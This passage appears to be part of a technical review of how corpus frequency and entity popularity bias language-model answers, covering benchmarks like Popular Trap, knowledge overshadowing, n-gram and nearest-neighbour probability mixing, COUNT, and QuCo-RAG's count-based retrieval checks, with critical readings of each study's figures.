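The design of Popular Trap does not determine which of the three wrong options a model picks, so this choice should be more revealing. The paper's appendix defines a high-popularity selection as either of the two most popular options out of four. Both are wrong under Popular Trap, so if errors were spread evenly over the wrong options, two-thirds would fall on these two. The reported rates imply that they account for 94% to 96% of errors for Llama-3-8B and four other open models on MuSiQue.

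The reported rates appear to show a very strong preference for the best-known names, but they are poor evidence until someone recomputes them from the models' answers, because they can't all follow the stated definition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong on 41.3% of the Popular Trap questions, but its reported high-popularity selection rate is 50.5%, which is impossible if the two most popular options are always wrong. The rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1-mini have the same problem. The share for the open models is also suspicious because it hardly varies, although their accuracy ranges from 31% to 53%.

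The stronger models lost about six or seven points of accuracy, which is a more believable measure of the bias than 66%. On the 874 MuSiQue questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 65.1% with random options to 58.7% under Popular Trap, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4%, and o1-mini from 70.1% to 64.5%. Claude scored 67.3% under Reverse Control. Popularity may not explain the whole drop, because GPT-4o rated popular wrong answers as slightly more plausible, with a correlation of about 0.2. Choosing the three most popular of 20 may therefore have made the options somewhat harder to reject for other reasons.

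The effect in *None of the Above* is also modest. The models selected the correct "None of the above" 11% of the time and the most popular wrong option 34% of the time. If the errors had been spread evenly, each wrong option would have received about 30%, so the most popular one got only about four points more. This is a better comparison than the one Abdallah and colleagues stress, that the models chose the most popular wrong option three times as often as the correct answer. Accuracy was low mainly because most models tend not to reject all the named answers. Qwen2.5-7B chose "None of the above" on 3% of the MuSiQue questions and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 69%, a difference that has little to do with which names are popular.

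### Popularity in the training text

Both studies measure popularity through Wikipedia, assuming that names popular there are also common in training text. For most models, only the developer can check this, but the developers of the OLMo models publish their training corpus, Dolma. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens of Dolma and counted how often the names of people, places, organisations, artworks and products occur. From each of the five types, they kept the 200 most common and the 200 rarest of a random sample, 2,000 entities in all.

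They then asked two OLMo models which entity is more popular in every pair within a type, and turned the answers into a ranking. The table shows how well this ranking and one based on Wikipedia page views agree with the counts from the training text. The values are rank correlations averaged over the five types.

| Ranking | All entities | Rarest 200 | Most common 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
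| OLMo-3-7B | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

The high correlations in the first column mostly reflect the choice of entities. The sample leaves out names of medium frequency, so a ranking can correlate well with the counts just by separating common names from rare ones. A ranking that separates the two groups perfectly but orders the names within each at random has an expected correlation of 0.75, because the difference between the groups accounts for three-quarters of the variance in ranks.

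The other two columns show that, within each group, the models' rankings matched the training counts more closely than page views did, although the agreement was weak for rare names. This suggests that models learn something about how common a name is in their training text beyond what its Wikipedia traffic would predict. It also means that page views give almost no information about exposure to rare names, where frequency priors are riskiest.

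Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments match training exposure more closely than they match Wikipedia page views. They don't test this directly, because they correlate exposure with the judgments and with page views, but don't correlate the judgments with page views. The experiment also asked about popularity itself, and a model may correctly judge that one director is better known than another without that affecting its answer about a film.

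### Knowledge overshadowing

A model can give a popular wrong answer even if its training text contains no false statements. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that names Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. A model can make this mistake without any text calling him a singer if it gives "North Korea" much more weight than "singer".

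For example, one of their training sets contains short descriptions of invented events, each with the question of where it took place. The answer is Dubai for five of the events and Istanbul for one.

1. All six examples share the wording of the question. Only the description of the event shows which answer is right.
2. During training, the model sees Dubai follow the shared wording five times and Istanbul once.
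3. If the model gives the description too little weight, its prediction moves toward whatever usually follows the shared wording.
4. Asked about the sixth event, it then answers Dubai. If it ignored the description completely, it would give Dubai a probability of 5/6, or 83%, and greedy decoding would produce Dubai every time.

The result is a false statement assembled from true ones. To measure how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues define a relative hallucination rate:

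R = P(common answer | rare case) / P(common answer | common case)

R is how often the model gives the common answer when the rare one is right, divided by how often it gives the common answer when the common one is right. R is 0 if the model never gives the common answer when the rare one is right, and 1 if the distinguishing words make no difference.

Zhang and colleagues relate R to three quantities. P is the number of common examples divided by the number of rare ones. L is the length of the shared and distinguishing words together, divided by the length of the distinguishing words alone. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", one word out of seven distinguishes the case, so L is 7. S is the size of the model. For the first of these, the law is

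R = α × log(P / P₀)

where α and P₀ are constants that they fitted to their results. The laws for L and S have the same form. A logarithm means that each doubling adds the same amount. If R were 0.2 at a ratio of 5 to 1 and 0.3 at 10 to 1, it would be 0.4 at 20 to 1. The law can hold only over a limited range, since it gives negative rates when P is below P₀ and rates that grow without limit when P is very large.

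To obtain the law, they trained models from scratch on sentences of randomly chosen tokens, so that no outside knowledge could interfere. They varied one factor at a time: P from 2 to 100, L from 1 to 100, and model size from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. P and L stayed at 5 when they were not being varied. The error rate rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of each factor. They then fine-tuned existing models on invented facts in ordinary English, such as the events in Dubai and Istanbul, and the law predicted the new error rates with an average relative error of 8%.

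This is good evidence that imbalance in training data can cause popular wrong answers, because the experimenters set the imbalance themselves. It is less clear how far the exact law applies to large models trained on ordinary text. The synthetic set had only 11,800 examples, and a real corpus usually states a fact in many wordings, giving the model more ways to distinguish the cases. The finding that larger models do worse is especially uncertain. On Ni and colleagues' film questions, 56%, 48% and 55% of the wrong answers from Qwen2.5 models of increasing size were more popular than the right answer, which shows no trend.

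Zhang and colleagues also looked for the effect in an older OLMo model. When asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, the model answered Albert Einstein. They give five such examples, which illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is. They propose a decoding method that gives neglected words more weight.

### Frequency as a shortcut in reasoning

Frequency can also affect a model's judgment of whether one statement follows from another. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this on LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B. Someone who sprints is running, for example, but someone who runs isn't necessarily sprinting. The more specific word is usually rarer, so a model could often guess the direction correctly by checking whether the first statement uses rarer words than the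 second. McKenna and colleagues call this the relative frequency bias.

To separate the shortcut from real inference, they replaced the first statement in each pair with a random one, so that the second almost never followed from it. They also replaced names with labels such as "location X" to keep the models from recalling facts about the people or places. When the first statement used the rarer expression, the models were 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as likely to answer wrongly that the second followed. These estimates may be slightly high, because a manual check found that about 10% of the random pairs were valid inferences by accident, and such pairs may be more common when the first statement is more specific.

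Famous names also made models worse at recognising valid inferences. McKenna and colleagues replaced the original names in valid inferences with either rare or common ones, which left the inferences valid. GPT-3.5 recognised 66.5% of the inferences with rare names and 55.3% with common ones, and the other two models also did worse with common names. The more text about someone a model was trained on, the more its associations with that person seem to interfere with inferences that don't depend on who the person is.

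In newer models, familiar associations still override the details of a question. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) offer a formal account in which the odds between a tempting wrong answer and the right one depend on how often the association behind each occurred in training. The account assumes that the details of the question don't change the relative weight of the two answers. The advantage of the more frequent association follows almost directly from that assumption, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

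The main experiment has 2,925 questions, each with a short biography that fits two similar scientists and one fact that rules out one of them. For instance, a description that fits both Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein might add that the person did not formulate special relativity. Without web search, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Gemini helped write the questions, which may have favoured it. When the prompt included full profiles of both scientists, no model was wrong more than 3.4% of the time.

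Many of the errors occurred even though the models could supply the relevant facts. Hu and colleagues also asked the models separately about the deciding fact for each scientist. With little thinking time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 23.9% of the main questions, and in 61% of those cases it had answered both separate questions correctly. More thinking reduced its error rate to 6.2%. The models made similar mistakes on 500 everyday problems, with error rates from 3.6% to 36.4%. A typical problem is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there.

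If a preference for famous names caused the errors with scientists, the models should have done worst when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. Hu and colleagues measured fame by the page views, length and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page, and found the opposite in all eight model settings. Three of them are shown here:

| Model | Error rate, wrong scientist more famous | Error rate, other questions |
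|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 17.4% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 34.7% | 41.3% |

Hu and colleagues suggest that the models follow specific associations, such as one between a scientist and an award, and not fame in general. They didn't measure how often those associations occur in the training text. Another likely reason is that training text contains more information about famous people. To reject a candidate, a model has to have learned that the deciding fact doesn't fit, and it is more likely to have learned this about Einstein than about an obscure chemist. Fame can thus draw a model toward a wrong answer but also make that answer easier to reject. A prior based on fame would add only to the first effect, and it would favour the wrong scientist in 61% of these questions, most of which the models already answer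 correctly.

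## Mixing n-gram counts and nearest neighbours into next-token probabilities

A developer can use corpus frequency while a model generates an answer by adjusting the probability of each next token according to what followed similar text in a corpus. Most of these methods are designed to predict text better, and some of their developers also hoped to improve the recall of rare facts. Working through the counts for a single prompt shows how these methods can change the probability of a popular falsehood.

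### Looking up "Cracking your knuckles causes"

Suppose a program has to continue the prompt "Cracking your knuckles causes" from counts alone. In an invented corpus, this phrase occurs 200 times, ignoring capitalization. The next word is "arthritis" in 120 cases and "no", as in "causes no harm", in 30. If we treat each word as one token for simplicity, the basic n-gram formula gives "arthritis" a probability of 120/200, or 0.6, and "no" a probability of 30/200, or 0.15.

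A word that never follows the full context, such as "inflammation", would get zero. Backoff avoids this by dropping words from the start of the context until the count is positive. In a simple version called stupid backoff, each dropped word also multiplies the score by 0.4:

S(w | h) = cnt(h w) / cnt(h), if "h w" occurs in the corpus

S(w | h) = 0.4 × S(w | h without its first word), if it does not

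Here h is the context and w is the next word. If "inflammation" never follows "your knuckles causes" either, but follows "knuckles causes" in 4 of 400 cases, its score is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.01, or 0.0016. These scores don't add up to 1, but they still rank the candidates.

As with the web page that debunked the John Glenn myth, the count ignores whether the writer believes the claim. The 120 occurrences of "arthritis" could include all of these:

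- "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis."
- "It is a myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis."
- "People say that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, but they are wrong."

Only the first asserts the myth, but all three raise the probability of "arthritis" after a prompt that contains no word of denial.

A longer context would distinguish the second sentence from the first, because "It is a myth that" comes before the predicted word. It wouldn't help with the third, however long it was, since the denial comes afterwards and an n-gram context contains only the words before the predicted one.

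### Contexts of any length

Long contexts are also often missing from the corpus. Even a huge corpus probably doesn't contain the prompt "After reviewing the X-rays, the team found no evidence that cracking your knuckles causes". The program then has to remove words from the left until it finds a match, and it may remove "no evidence" in the process.

Infini-gram, the phrase-counting system of Liu and colleagues, chooses the length automatically. It uses the longest ending of the prompt that occurs in the corpus at all:

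P(w | prompt) = cnt(h w) / cnt(h), where h is the longest ending of the prompt with cnt(h) > 0

Unlike stupid backoff, infini-gram stops shortening the context as soon as it finds a match in the corpus, even if many next words then get a probability of zero. Suppose that "no evidence that cracking your knuckles causes" occurs three times, always before "arthritis". Infini-gram gives "arthritis" a probability of 1 based on three passages, which may all be copies of one press release. The finished sentence is true in this case, but a false completion would also get a probability of 1 if the only three passages repeated the same mistake.

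Infini-gram sorts every position in the corpus by the text that starts there, so all occurrences of a phrase sit in one unbroken stretch of the list. To count a phrase, the program only has to find where the stretch begins and ends. This avoids storing a table of every phrase of every length, which no computer could do for a corpus of this size. A count takes about 20 milliseconds in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, and Liu and colleagues built indexes for 5 trillion tokens in total.

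Infini-gram first tested how well n-gram counts alone predict human writing. Its model gave the actual next token more than half of the probability in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a model limited to five-token sequences. When the corpus contained only one continuation of the context, it did so in 75% of cases. The paper then mixed the count-based probabilities linearly with those of neural models, using one weight λ for contexts with a single known continuation and another for the rest.

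The main measure of success was perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token

A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better and 1 is perfect. On the Pile, a large, varied text collection, mixing lowered the perplexity of Llama-2 70B from 4.65 to 3.95. For the 13-billion-parameter version, it closed 23% of the gap to a perfect score, but only 0% to 6% on Wikipedia articles newer than the corpus, depending on the month. The test sets differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that the counts help much less with text that has few near-copies in the corpus.

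Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, whether or not the text is true. If a test document contains the false claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a model scores better by giving "arthritis" a higher probability.

There is less evidence on facts. Liu and colleagues observed that infini-gram is good at finishing a name, such as "Trinity College" once the text has reached "Tr", but not at recalling which name should come next. They also say, without giving figures, that it greatly outperformed Llama-2 70B on tests such as LAMA, which ask for the missing word in factual statements. In preliminary experiments, mixing could harm open-ended writing, because infini-gram sometimes predicted irrelevant tokens and the text went off topic.

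### How much of this models have already learned

Mixing in n-gram counts helps less when the model was trained on the text the counts come from. With counts from the Pile, mixing closed 34% of the gap to a perfect score for the largest GPT-2, which was not trained on the Pile. It closed 16% for GPT-Neo 1.3B, which is similar in size and was trained on the Pile.

Neural models seem to go through n-gram-like phases as they train. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared n-gram probabilities with the predictions of 1,418 snapshots of models from three architectures, ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Early in training, the predictions followed how common each word is overall. Later they matched the probabilities of two-word sequences, then three-word ones, and so on up to five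 words, the longest tested.

A word's overall frequency, its probability after the preceding four words, and its similarity in meaning to the context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities early in training, and at least half of it later. Larger models moved further from plain word frequency. But late in training, models still gave common words more probability than the five-word sequences justified.

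This supports the worry about counting the same evidence twice, since a prior based on word frequency would strengthen a bias the models already have. It is weaker evidence about factual answers, because Michaelov and colleagues built their test only from sentences with no capital letters after the first word, which excludes nearly all names of people and places.

### Nearest neighbours instead of exact matches

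An n-gram lookup needs the same words in the same order, so "cracking your knuckles causes" finds nothing in "popping your finger joints leads to". The kNN-LM, which Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Generalization through Memorization*, looks for similar contexts instead:

1. **Store.** The model reads a corpus once. At every position, the program saves the model's internal vector for the text so far, together with the token that came next.
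2. **Search.** When the model is about to predict a token, the program finds the k stored vectors closest to the current one. Khandelwal and colleagues used k = 1,024.
3. **Weight.** Each neighbour votes for the token that followed it, and closer neighbours get larger votes.
4. **Mix.** The program averages the result with the model's own probabilities, using the interpolation weight λ.

The third step can be written as

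p_kNN(w) ∝ Σ exp(−d / τ), summed over the neighbours that w followed

where d is a neighbour's distance. The temperature τ, which was not in the original version, controls how much distance matters.

Suppose the search finds four neighbours of the knuckle prompt. The closest, at distance 1, continues with "no", and three others at distance 2.5 continue with "arthritis". With τ = 1, "no" gets 60% of the votes. With τ = 10, the distances hardly matter and "arthritis" gets 72%, close to the 75% it would get if all four counted equally. (Real distances have a different scale, so a τ of 10 may not reduce their effect this much.) At a high temperature, the result therefore depends mostly on how many neighbours share a continuation. Frequency matters even at a low temperature, because a common continuation has more entries in the store and so more chances to be among the neighbours.

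The vectors summarise more than a thousand tokens of preceding text, so they could in principle separate a passage about myths from one that gives health warnings. But they include nothing after the predicted token, so kNN-LM, like an n-gram model, misses a correction at the end of the sentence.

On WikiText-103, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, kNN-LM lowered the perplexity of a 247-million-parameter model from 18.65 to 16.12, although the store held only text that the model had trained on. The best λ was 0.25. When the model had trained on Wikipedia and was tested on books, the best λ was 0.65, which is high enough for the neighbours to often outweigh the model's predictions. Mixing in an ordinary n-gram model improved perplexity by only about 0.2.

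Khandelwal and colleagues examined the cases where the neighbours helped most and found many rare patterns, such as names, facts and near-copies of stored sentences. They suggested that kNN-LM handles rare patterns well because it doesn't need to fit them all into the model's parameters. If so, this form of frequency mixing would help with rare facts, which relying on frequency usually makes less accurate.

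### Rare tokens become less likely

Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) tested that suggestion in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* and found little support for it. They used GPT2-XL, an old 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a λ of 0.25. The usual test articles contain few rare words, so they re-split WikiText-103 and moved documents with many unique phrases into the test set. On this harder set, kNN-LM still lowered perplexity from 17.30 to 15.68.

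The gain came mostly from common tokens. For tokens that occurred fewer than about 100,000 times in the store, the neighbours on average gave the correct token a lower probability than the model did. The gap was largest below 1,000 occurrences. Since the mix is a weighted average, the correct token then becomes less likely at any λ above zero. The table shows four of their examples, with the mixed probability worked out from the other two:

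| Correct token | Occurrences in store | Model alone | Neighbours | Mixed, λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intoxicated | 5 | 0.518 | 0.137 | 0.423 |
| FreeBSD | 6 | 0.320 | 0.029 | 0.247 |
| recommendation | 966 | 0.309 | 0.016 | 0.236 |
| song | 67,141 | 0.421 | 0.525 | 0.447 |

Nishida and colleagues found several causes. The simplest is that the search often misses rare tokens. When the correct token had fewer than ten occurrences, it was missing from even the 1,024 nearest neighbours more than half the time. Its p_kNN is then zero, and with λ = 0.25 it loses a quarter of the probability the language model gave it. Retrieving more neighbours makes the correct token more likely to appear, but also brings in more wrong ones.

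The search misses these tokens partly because the vectors for a rare token's contexts are spread unevenly and mixed with those of other tokens, while those for a common token tend to form a fairly regular cluster. For most tokens with fewer than ten occurrences, the nearest stored vector belonged to a different token. In one test sentence about FreeBSD, an operating system, the three closest neighbours were followed by "the", "Perl" and "a".

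The full vectors take up too much space, so the program stores compressed approximations, which are less accurate for rare tokens. This probably makes the problem only slightly worse, since the correlation between a token's approximation error and its gain from the neighbours was −0.20.

These results are somewhat weaker evidence of harm than they seem, because Nishida and colleagues compared average probabilities, while perplexity depends on average log probabilities. Suppose a rare token occurs twice. The model gives it probabilities of 0.6 and 0.001, and the neighbours give it 0 and 0.4. Mixing with λ = 0.25 changes the probabilities to 0.45 and about 0.1. Their average falls from 0.30 to 0.28, but the second probability rises about a hundredfold, and perplexity on the two tokens falls from about 41 to 5. Mixing can lower a token's probability by at most the fraction λ, but can raise it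 by a much larger factor. Nishida and colleagues acknowledge the difference between the two averages but expect similar trends.

Rare tokens are also different from rare facts. The store held about 117 million tokens, so a token that occurs 100,000 times makes up roughly one in every 1,170. That cutoff counts most names and ordinary nouns as rare, including those in very famous facts. An obscure fact can also consist of common tokens. For example, few sources may mention that a minor painter was born in May, even though the token "May" is common.

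In the knuckle example, the frequency of claims and the frequency of words favour different answers. "Arthritis" is the popular wrong answer but a fairly rare word, while "no" is extremely common and begins a true answer, so a bias toward common tokens would slightly favour the truth. *Long-Tail Crisis* shows that kNN-LM has trouble with rare words, so it is a doubtful remedy for the long tail, but we can't tell from the experiment whether kNN-LM favours popular claims.

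### COUNT

Infini-gram and kNN-LM both change the probabilities after the model has finished its calculation. COUNT, a method from October 2026, supplies the counts at the start. Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026), in *The Count*, describe how it works:

1. Before training, a program counts sequences of up to six tokens in the whole training corpus. For each context that is common enough, it saves the most frequent next tokens and their stupid-backoff scores.
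2. At each position in a text, COUNT looks up the endings of the text so far, up to six of them with different lengths.
3. It takes the eight highest-scoring next tokens for each ending. The model already has a vector for each of these, which it normally uses to score possible outputs. COUNT adds up the vectors, weighted by their scores.
4. It averages the results over the endings and adds them to the vector that represents the current token.

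As a formula, the added vector is

f = (1/J) × Σ_j Σ_k S(w_k | h_j) × B[w_k]

where h_j is one of the J endings, w_k one of its frequent next tokens and B[w_k] that token's vector. After "Cracking your knuckles causes", the model's input would include a hint that points mostly toward "arthritis".

In output mixing, the probabilities alone determine the λ at which the popular answer overtakes the model's own. With COUNT, the hint's effect depends on the model's training. The later layers can combine the hint with the rest of the text, so a model could learn to rely on it less after "It is a myth that", but nobody has tested whether it does. If "arthritis" often follows the prompt in the training text, training would reward reliance on the hint.

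COUNT also leaves out much of the long tail. The largest table keeps only contexts that occur at least 265 times. With the invented counts above, it would have no entry for "cracking your knuckles causes" (200 occurrences) or for "your knuckles causes" if that occurs 250 times. The longest usable ending would be "knuckles causes", which omits "cracking". A true continuation also adds nothing to the hint if it is not among the eight most frequent.

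Magnusson and colleagues trained models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with and without COUNT. A standard model would have needed 46% to 89% more computing power to predict text as well as one with COUNT, and 6% to 56% more to do as well on a set of tasks. COUNT's largest table takes up 797 gigabytes, but it is stored in ordinary computer memory, which is much cheaper than the memory on the chips that train the model. COUNT slowed training by only 2% to 7%. The results are strong for small models, but the experiments don't show how much a model hundreds of times larger would gain.

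Magnusson and colleagues also mixed the same counts into the standard models' outputs, either linearly with λ = 0.1 or by multiplication with α = 0.1. COUNT gave better general results than both. They used the same weights for every model, so tuning them might have narrowed the gap. For a model with 190 million parameters, they also tried mixing during training and let the model learn the weight, but this worked no better than mixing afterwards.

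Because the table is separate from the model, a developer can replace it without retraining the model. Magnusson and colleagues built tables from mathematical, biomedical and legal text and combined their scores linearly with those of the general table, giving the specialised scores a weight of λ. At λ = 0.25, the billion-parameter model gave the reference answers a higher probability in all three fields. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose on average in mathematics and law, but the biomedical results were mixed. The gains in probability may also be slightly overstated, because Magnusson and colleagues reported this λ as the value that helped in all three fields.

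The biomedical collection was the largest of the three, with 95 billion tokens against 11 and 12 billion, so a lack of data doesn't explain the mixed results. One possible reason is the limit on table size, which meant dropping every biomedical context that occurred fewer than 45 times, compared with cutoffs of 4 for mathematics and 8 for law. Medical questions may depend more on those rarer contexts.

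A developer can also read and edit individual entries, for example by removing "arthritis" from the row for "knuckles causes". This would weaken the hint toward the myth but make it harder for the model to predict the sentence that debunks it.

### Tests on misconceptions

None of these four papers measures whether mixing makes popular falsehoods more common in a model's answers:

| Study | Method | Main outcomes |
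|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Infini-gram, mixed at the output | Agreement with the actual next token; perplexity |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | kNN-LM | Perplexity |
| Nishida and colleagues | kNN-LM | Perplexity; average probability of rare and common tokens |
| Magnusson and colleagues | COUNT | Loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on 11 text sources; probability of reference answers in 74 task settings; accuracy in 41 of them |

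COUNT's tasks cover science, medicine, code, mathematics, common sense and reading, but none targets misconceptions. No one appears to have published a test of n-gram mixing on questions that target them.

Two studies have tested kNN-LM on TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues' set of 817 questions, many of which have a popular false answer. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution*, using Llama-2 chat models and a store built from Wikipedia. They also tested their own method, NEST, which sets a new mixing weight for each token and can copy whole phrases from the store. They scored each answer by its best match with a true reference answer minus its best match with a false one, using BLEU, which matches short sequences of words, and ROUGE-1, which matches single words.

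| Model size | Model alone (BLEU / ROUGE-1) | kNN-LM | NEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | −0.02 / 0.42 | 0.13 / 0.66 | 0.03 / 0.45 |
| 13 billion | 0.13 / 0.81 | 0.20 / 0.95 | 0.29 / 0.98 |
| 70 billion | 0.14 / 0.70 | 0.08 / 0.58 | 0.17 / 0.70 |

The paper concludes that both methods consistently beat the models alone, but kNN-LM lowered both scores for the largest model. Matching words is also a poor test of truth. "Cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis" shares most of its words with the myth, so the score, like an n-gram count, poorly distinguishes the denial from the myth.

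The second study found almost no effect. In *MLP Memory*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025) used kNN-LM with λ = 0.1, again with Wikipedia as the store. The TruthfulQA score rose from 29.16 to 29.22 for Llama-2 7B and from 32.09 to 32.33 for Mistral 7B. Each of the 817 questions is worth 0.12 points, so these gains amount to about half a question and two questions. Wei and colleagues then trained a small network to imitate the neighbours' next-token probabilities, which raised the scores by 0.88 and 0.45 points. They tuned λ for this network on each task but kept it fixed for kNN-LM, so the comparison favours the network.

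Differences this small mean little, especially since *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for false statements by language models, warns that some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are wrong or outdated. The choice of corpus matters more, because Wikipedia's editors try to keep myths out or label them as myths, so its text probably repeats far fewer of them as fact than the open web does. Both tests therefore leave out the riskier case, a store with many pages that assert the popular falsehood.

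## Checking generated claims against corpus counts

A program can also use corpus counts to check text that a model has already written. It looks up how often the parts of each claim occur together in the corpus and treats a low count as a warning. Counts used this way only determine when the system stops to look something up, whereas counts that a developer mixes into next-token probabilities affect which words the model writes.

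### How QuCo-RAG decides when to search

Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, use counts to decide when a model should search Wikipedia. Earlier systems of this kind mostly relied on the model's own uncertainty, for example by searching when it gave its next words a low probability. That fails when a model is confident and wrong. QuCo-RAG runs two checks instead:

1. **Before the answer.** A program extracts the entities in the question and looks up how often each occurs in the model's training corpus. If the average is below 1,000, the system searches Wikipedia for the question and places the top three passages in the model's input.
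2. **After each sentence.** A small language model turns the sentence into triplets of two entities and a relation, such as "Beowulf & Grendel", "directed by", "Sturla Gunnarsson". The system counts how often the two entities occur within 1,000 tokens of each other. If the count is zero for any triplet, it searches for the first entity and the relation, and the model rewrites the sentence.

In one example from the paper, the model must name the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The film's name is rare, so the first check triggers a search, and the model correctly names the director as Xawery Żuławski. It then gives his mother as Anna Żuławski. Those two names never occur together in the corpus, so the system searches for "Xawery Żuławski mother", and the model corrects the name to Małgorzata Braunek. The search query leaves out the suspect name, which might have brought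 up irrelevant pages.

This is a weaker use of frequency than a frequency prior, because the second check treats one co-occurrence and a million alike, so a more popular rival gains nothing from its higher count. If the check flags a true claim, the only harm is an unnecessary search, provided that the model keeps the claim after reading the results. But popular claims still have an advantage, because the system never re-examines them.

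### Gains in accuracy

Min and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 questions each from 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA, two sets whose questions require combining several facts. They mainly used OLMo-2 models, whose developers publish the training corpus of about 4 trillion tokens. The table shows exact match, the percentage of answers that match the reference answer exactly. The other methods tested include searching once for every question, searching after every sentence, and four methods based on the model's uncertainty.

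| Model and question set | No search | Best rival | QuCo-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 20.1 | 25.3 | 32.7 |
| 7B, HotpotQA | 22.6 | 29.7 | 35.3 |
| 13B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 28.5 | 29.7 | 41.7 |
| 13B, HotpotQA | 24.4 | 29.7 | 35.0 |
| 32B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 33.3 | 37.4 | 46.8 |
| 32B, HotpotQA | 22.0 | 30.8 | 41.6 |

QuCo-RAG beat the best rival by 5 to 12 points. It also outperformed its rivals with models whose training text is secret, using the OLMo-2 counts as a stand-in. With GPT-5-chat, it scored 59.7% on 2WikiMultihopQA, against 51.0% for the best rival.

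Not all of this gain seems to come from the counts. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the 7B model scored 27.6% with only the first check, where the system either searches once at the start or doesn't search at all. Min and colleagues tested both options as baselines and reported the results by entity frequency. Combining their search-once results for questions below the threshold with their no-search results for the rest gives 22.4%. The five-point gap presumably comes from another difference between the implementations, such as the prompt.

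The second check is better supported, because adding it to the same system raised exact match from 27.6% to 32.7%. Some of that improvement may still come from searching more. When the second check required 20 co-occurrences instead of one, the average number of searches per question rose from 2.61 to 3.23 and exact match rose to 34.3%. A stricter test would compare the check with a system that searches equally often, using the same kind of query, but at random points.

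The table shows the 7B model's exact match on 2WikiMultihopQA by the average number of times that a question's entities occur in the corpus:

| Average count | Questions | No search | One search | QuCo-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 12.8 | 13.9 | 22.8 |
| 1–10 | 117 | 11.1 | 20.5 | 28.2 |
| 11–50 | 119 | 13.4 | 25.2 | 26.9 |
| 51–100 | 66 | 27.3 | 18.2 | 34.8 |
| 101–500 | 198 | 23.2 | 21.2 | 32.8 |
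| 501–1,000 | 71 | 29.6 | 40.8 | 39.4 |
| 1,000–5,000 | 141 | 24.1 | 29.1 | 41.8 |
| Over 5,000 | 108 | 25.9 | 29.6 | 42.6 |

QuCo-RAG helped with rare entities, on which the methods based on model uncertainty did little better than no search. But its gain over no search was as large in the last two rows, at about 17 points each, as in any row for rarer entities. The first check never triggers a search for questions in the last two rows, so much of the gain there probably comes from the second check. The first check triggers on about three-quarters of all the questions, and raising its threshold from 1,000 to 10 million changed exact match by no more than half a point.

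### False claims that pass the check

The second check does not test the relation between two entities. If a model gives the city where a director died as his birthplace, the check will probably pass the claim, because any biography of him is likely to mention both him and the city.

To see how often this happens, Min and colleagues took 200 wrong answers from each question set and had GPT-5.2 mark the sentences that contained made-up information.

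| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated sentences | 183 | 202 |
| Caught by the co-occurrence check | 95 (51.9%) | 95 (47.0%) |
| Missed | 88 | 107 |
| Misses with a wrong relation between entities that do co-occur | 60 (68.2%) | 63 (58.9%) |
| Caught after adding a phrase check | 149 (81.4%) | 156 (77.2%) |

The check flagged about half of the sentences in this sample, but the final answers were still wrong, so catching an error is often not enough to correct it. The check's overall detection rate is probably higher than one half, because the sample leaves out errors that the system caught and repaired.

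The optional phrase check in the last row applies when two entities co-occur. The program joins the entities and the relation into a single phrase and counts its exact occurrences. If there are none, the system searches. The check raised exact match by 2.1 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and 2.4 on HotpotQA, but increased the number of searches by 51% and 39%, respectively.

The higher detection rate is less impressive than it looks because a phrase of that length is often missing from a corpus even when the claim is true. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, looked up every five-token sequence from a set of ordinary questions in a corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens. They found no match for 44% of the sequences, many of them as plain as "asked king to send him". Two names and a relation usually take more than five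 tokens, and joining them can produce wording that nobody would write, such as "Coulson Wallop father Nigel Wallop".

The phrase check therefore probably flags many true claims too, but the audit covered only wrong answers, so it can't show how many. Suppose 80 of 100 claims are true, and the check flags half of the true ones and 80% of the false ones. Only 16 of the 56 flagged claims would then be false.

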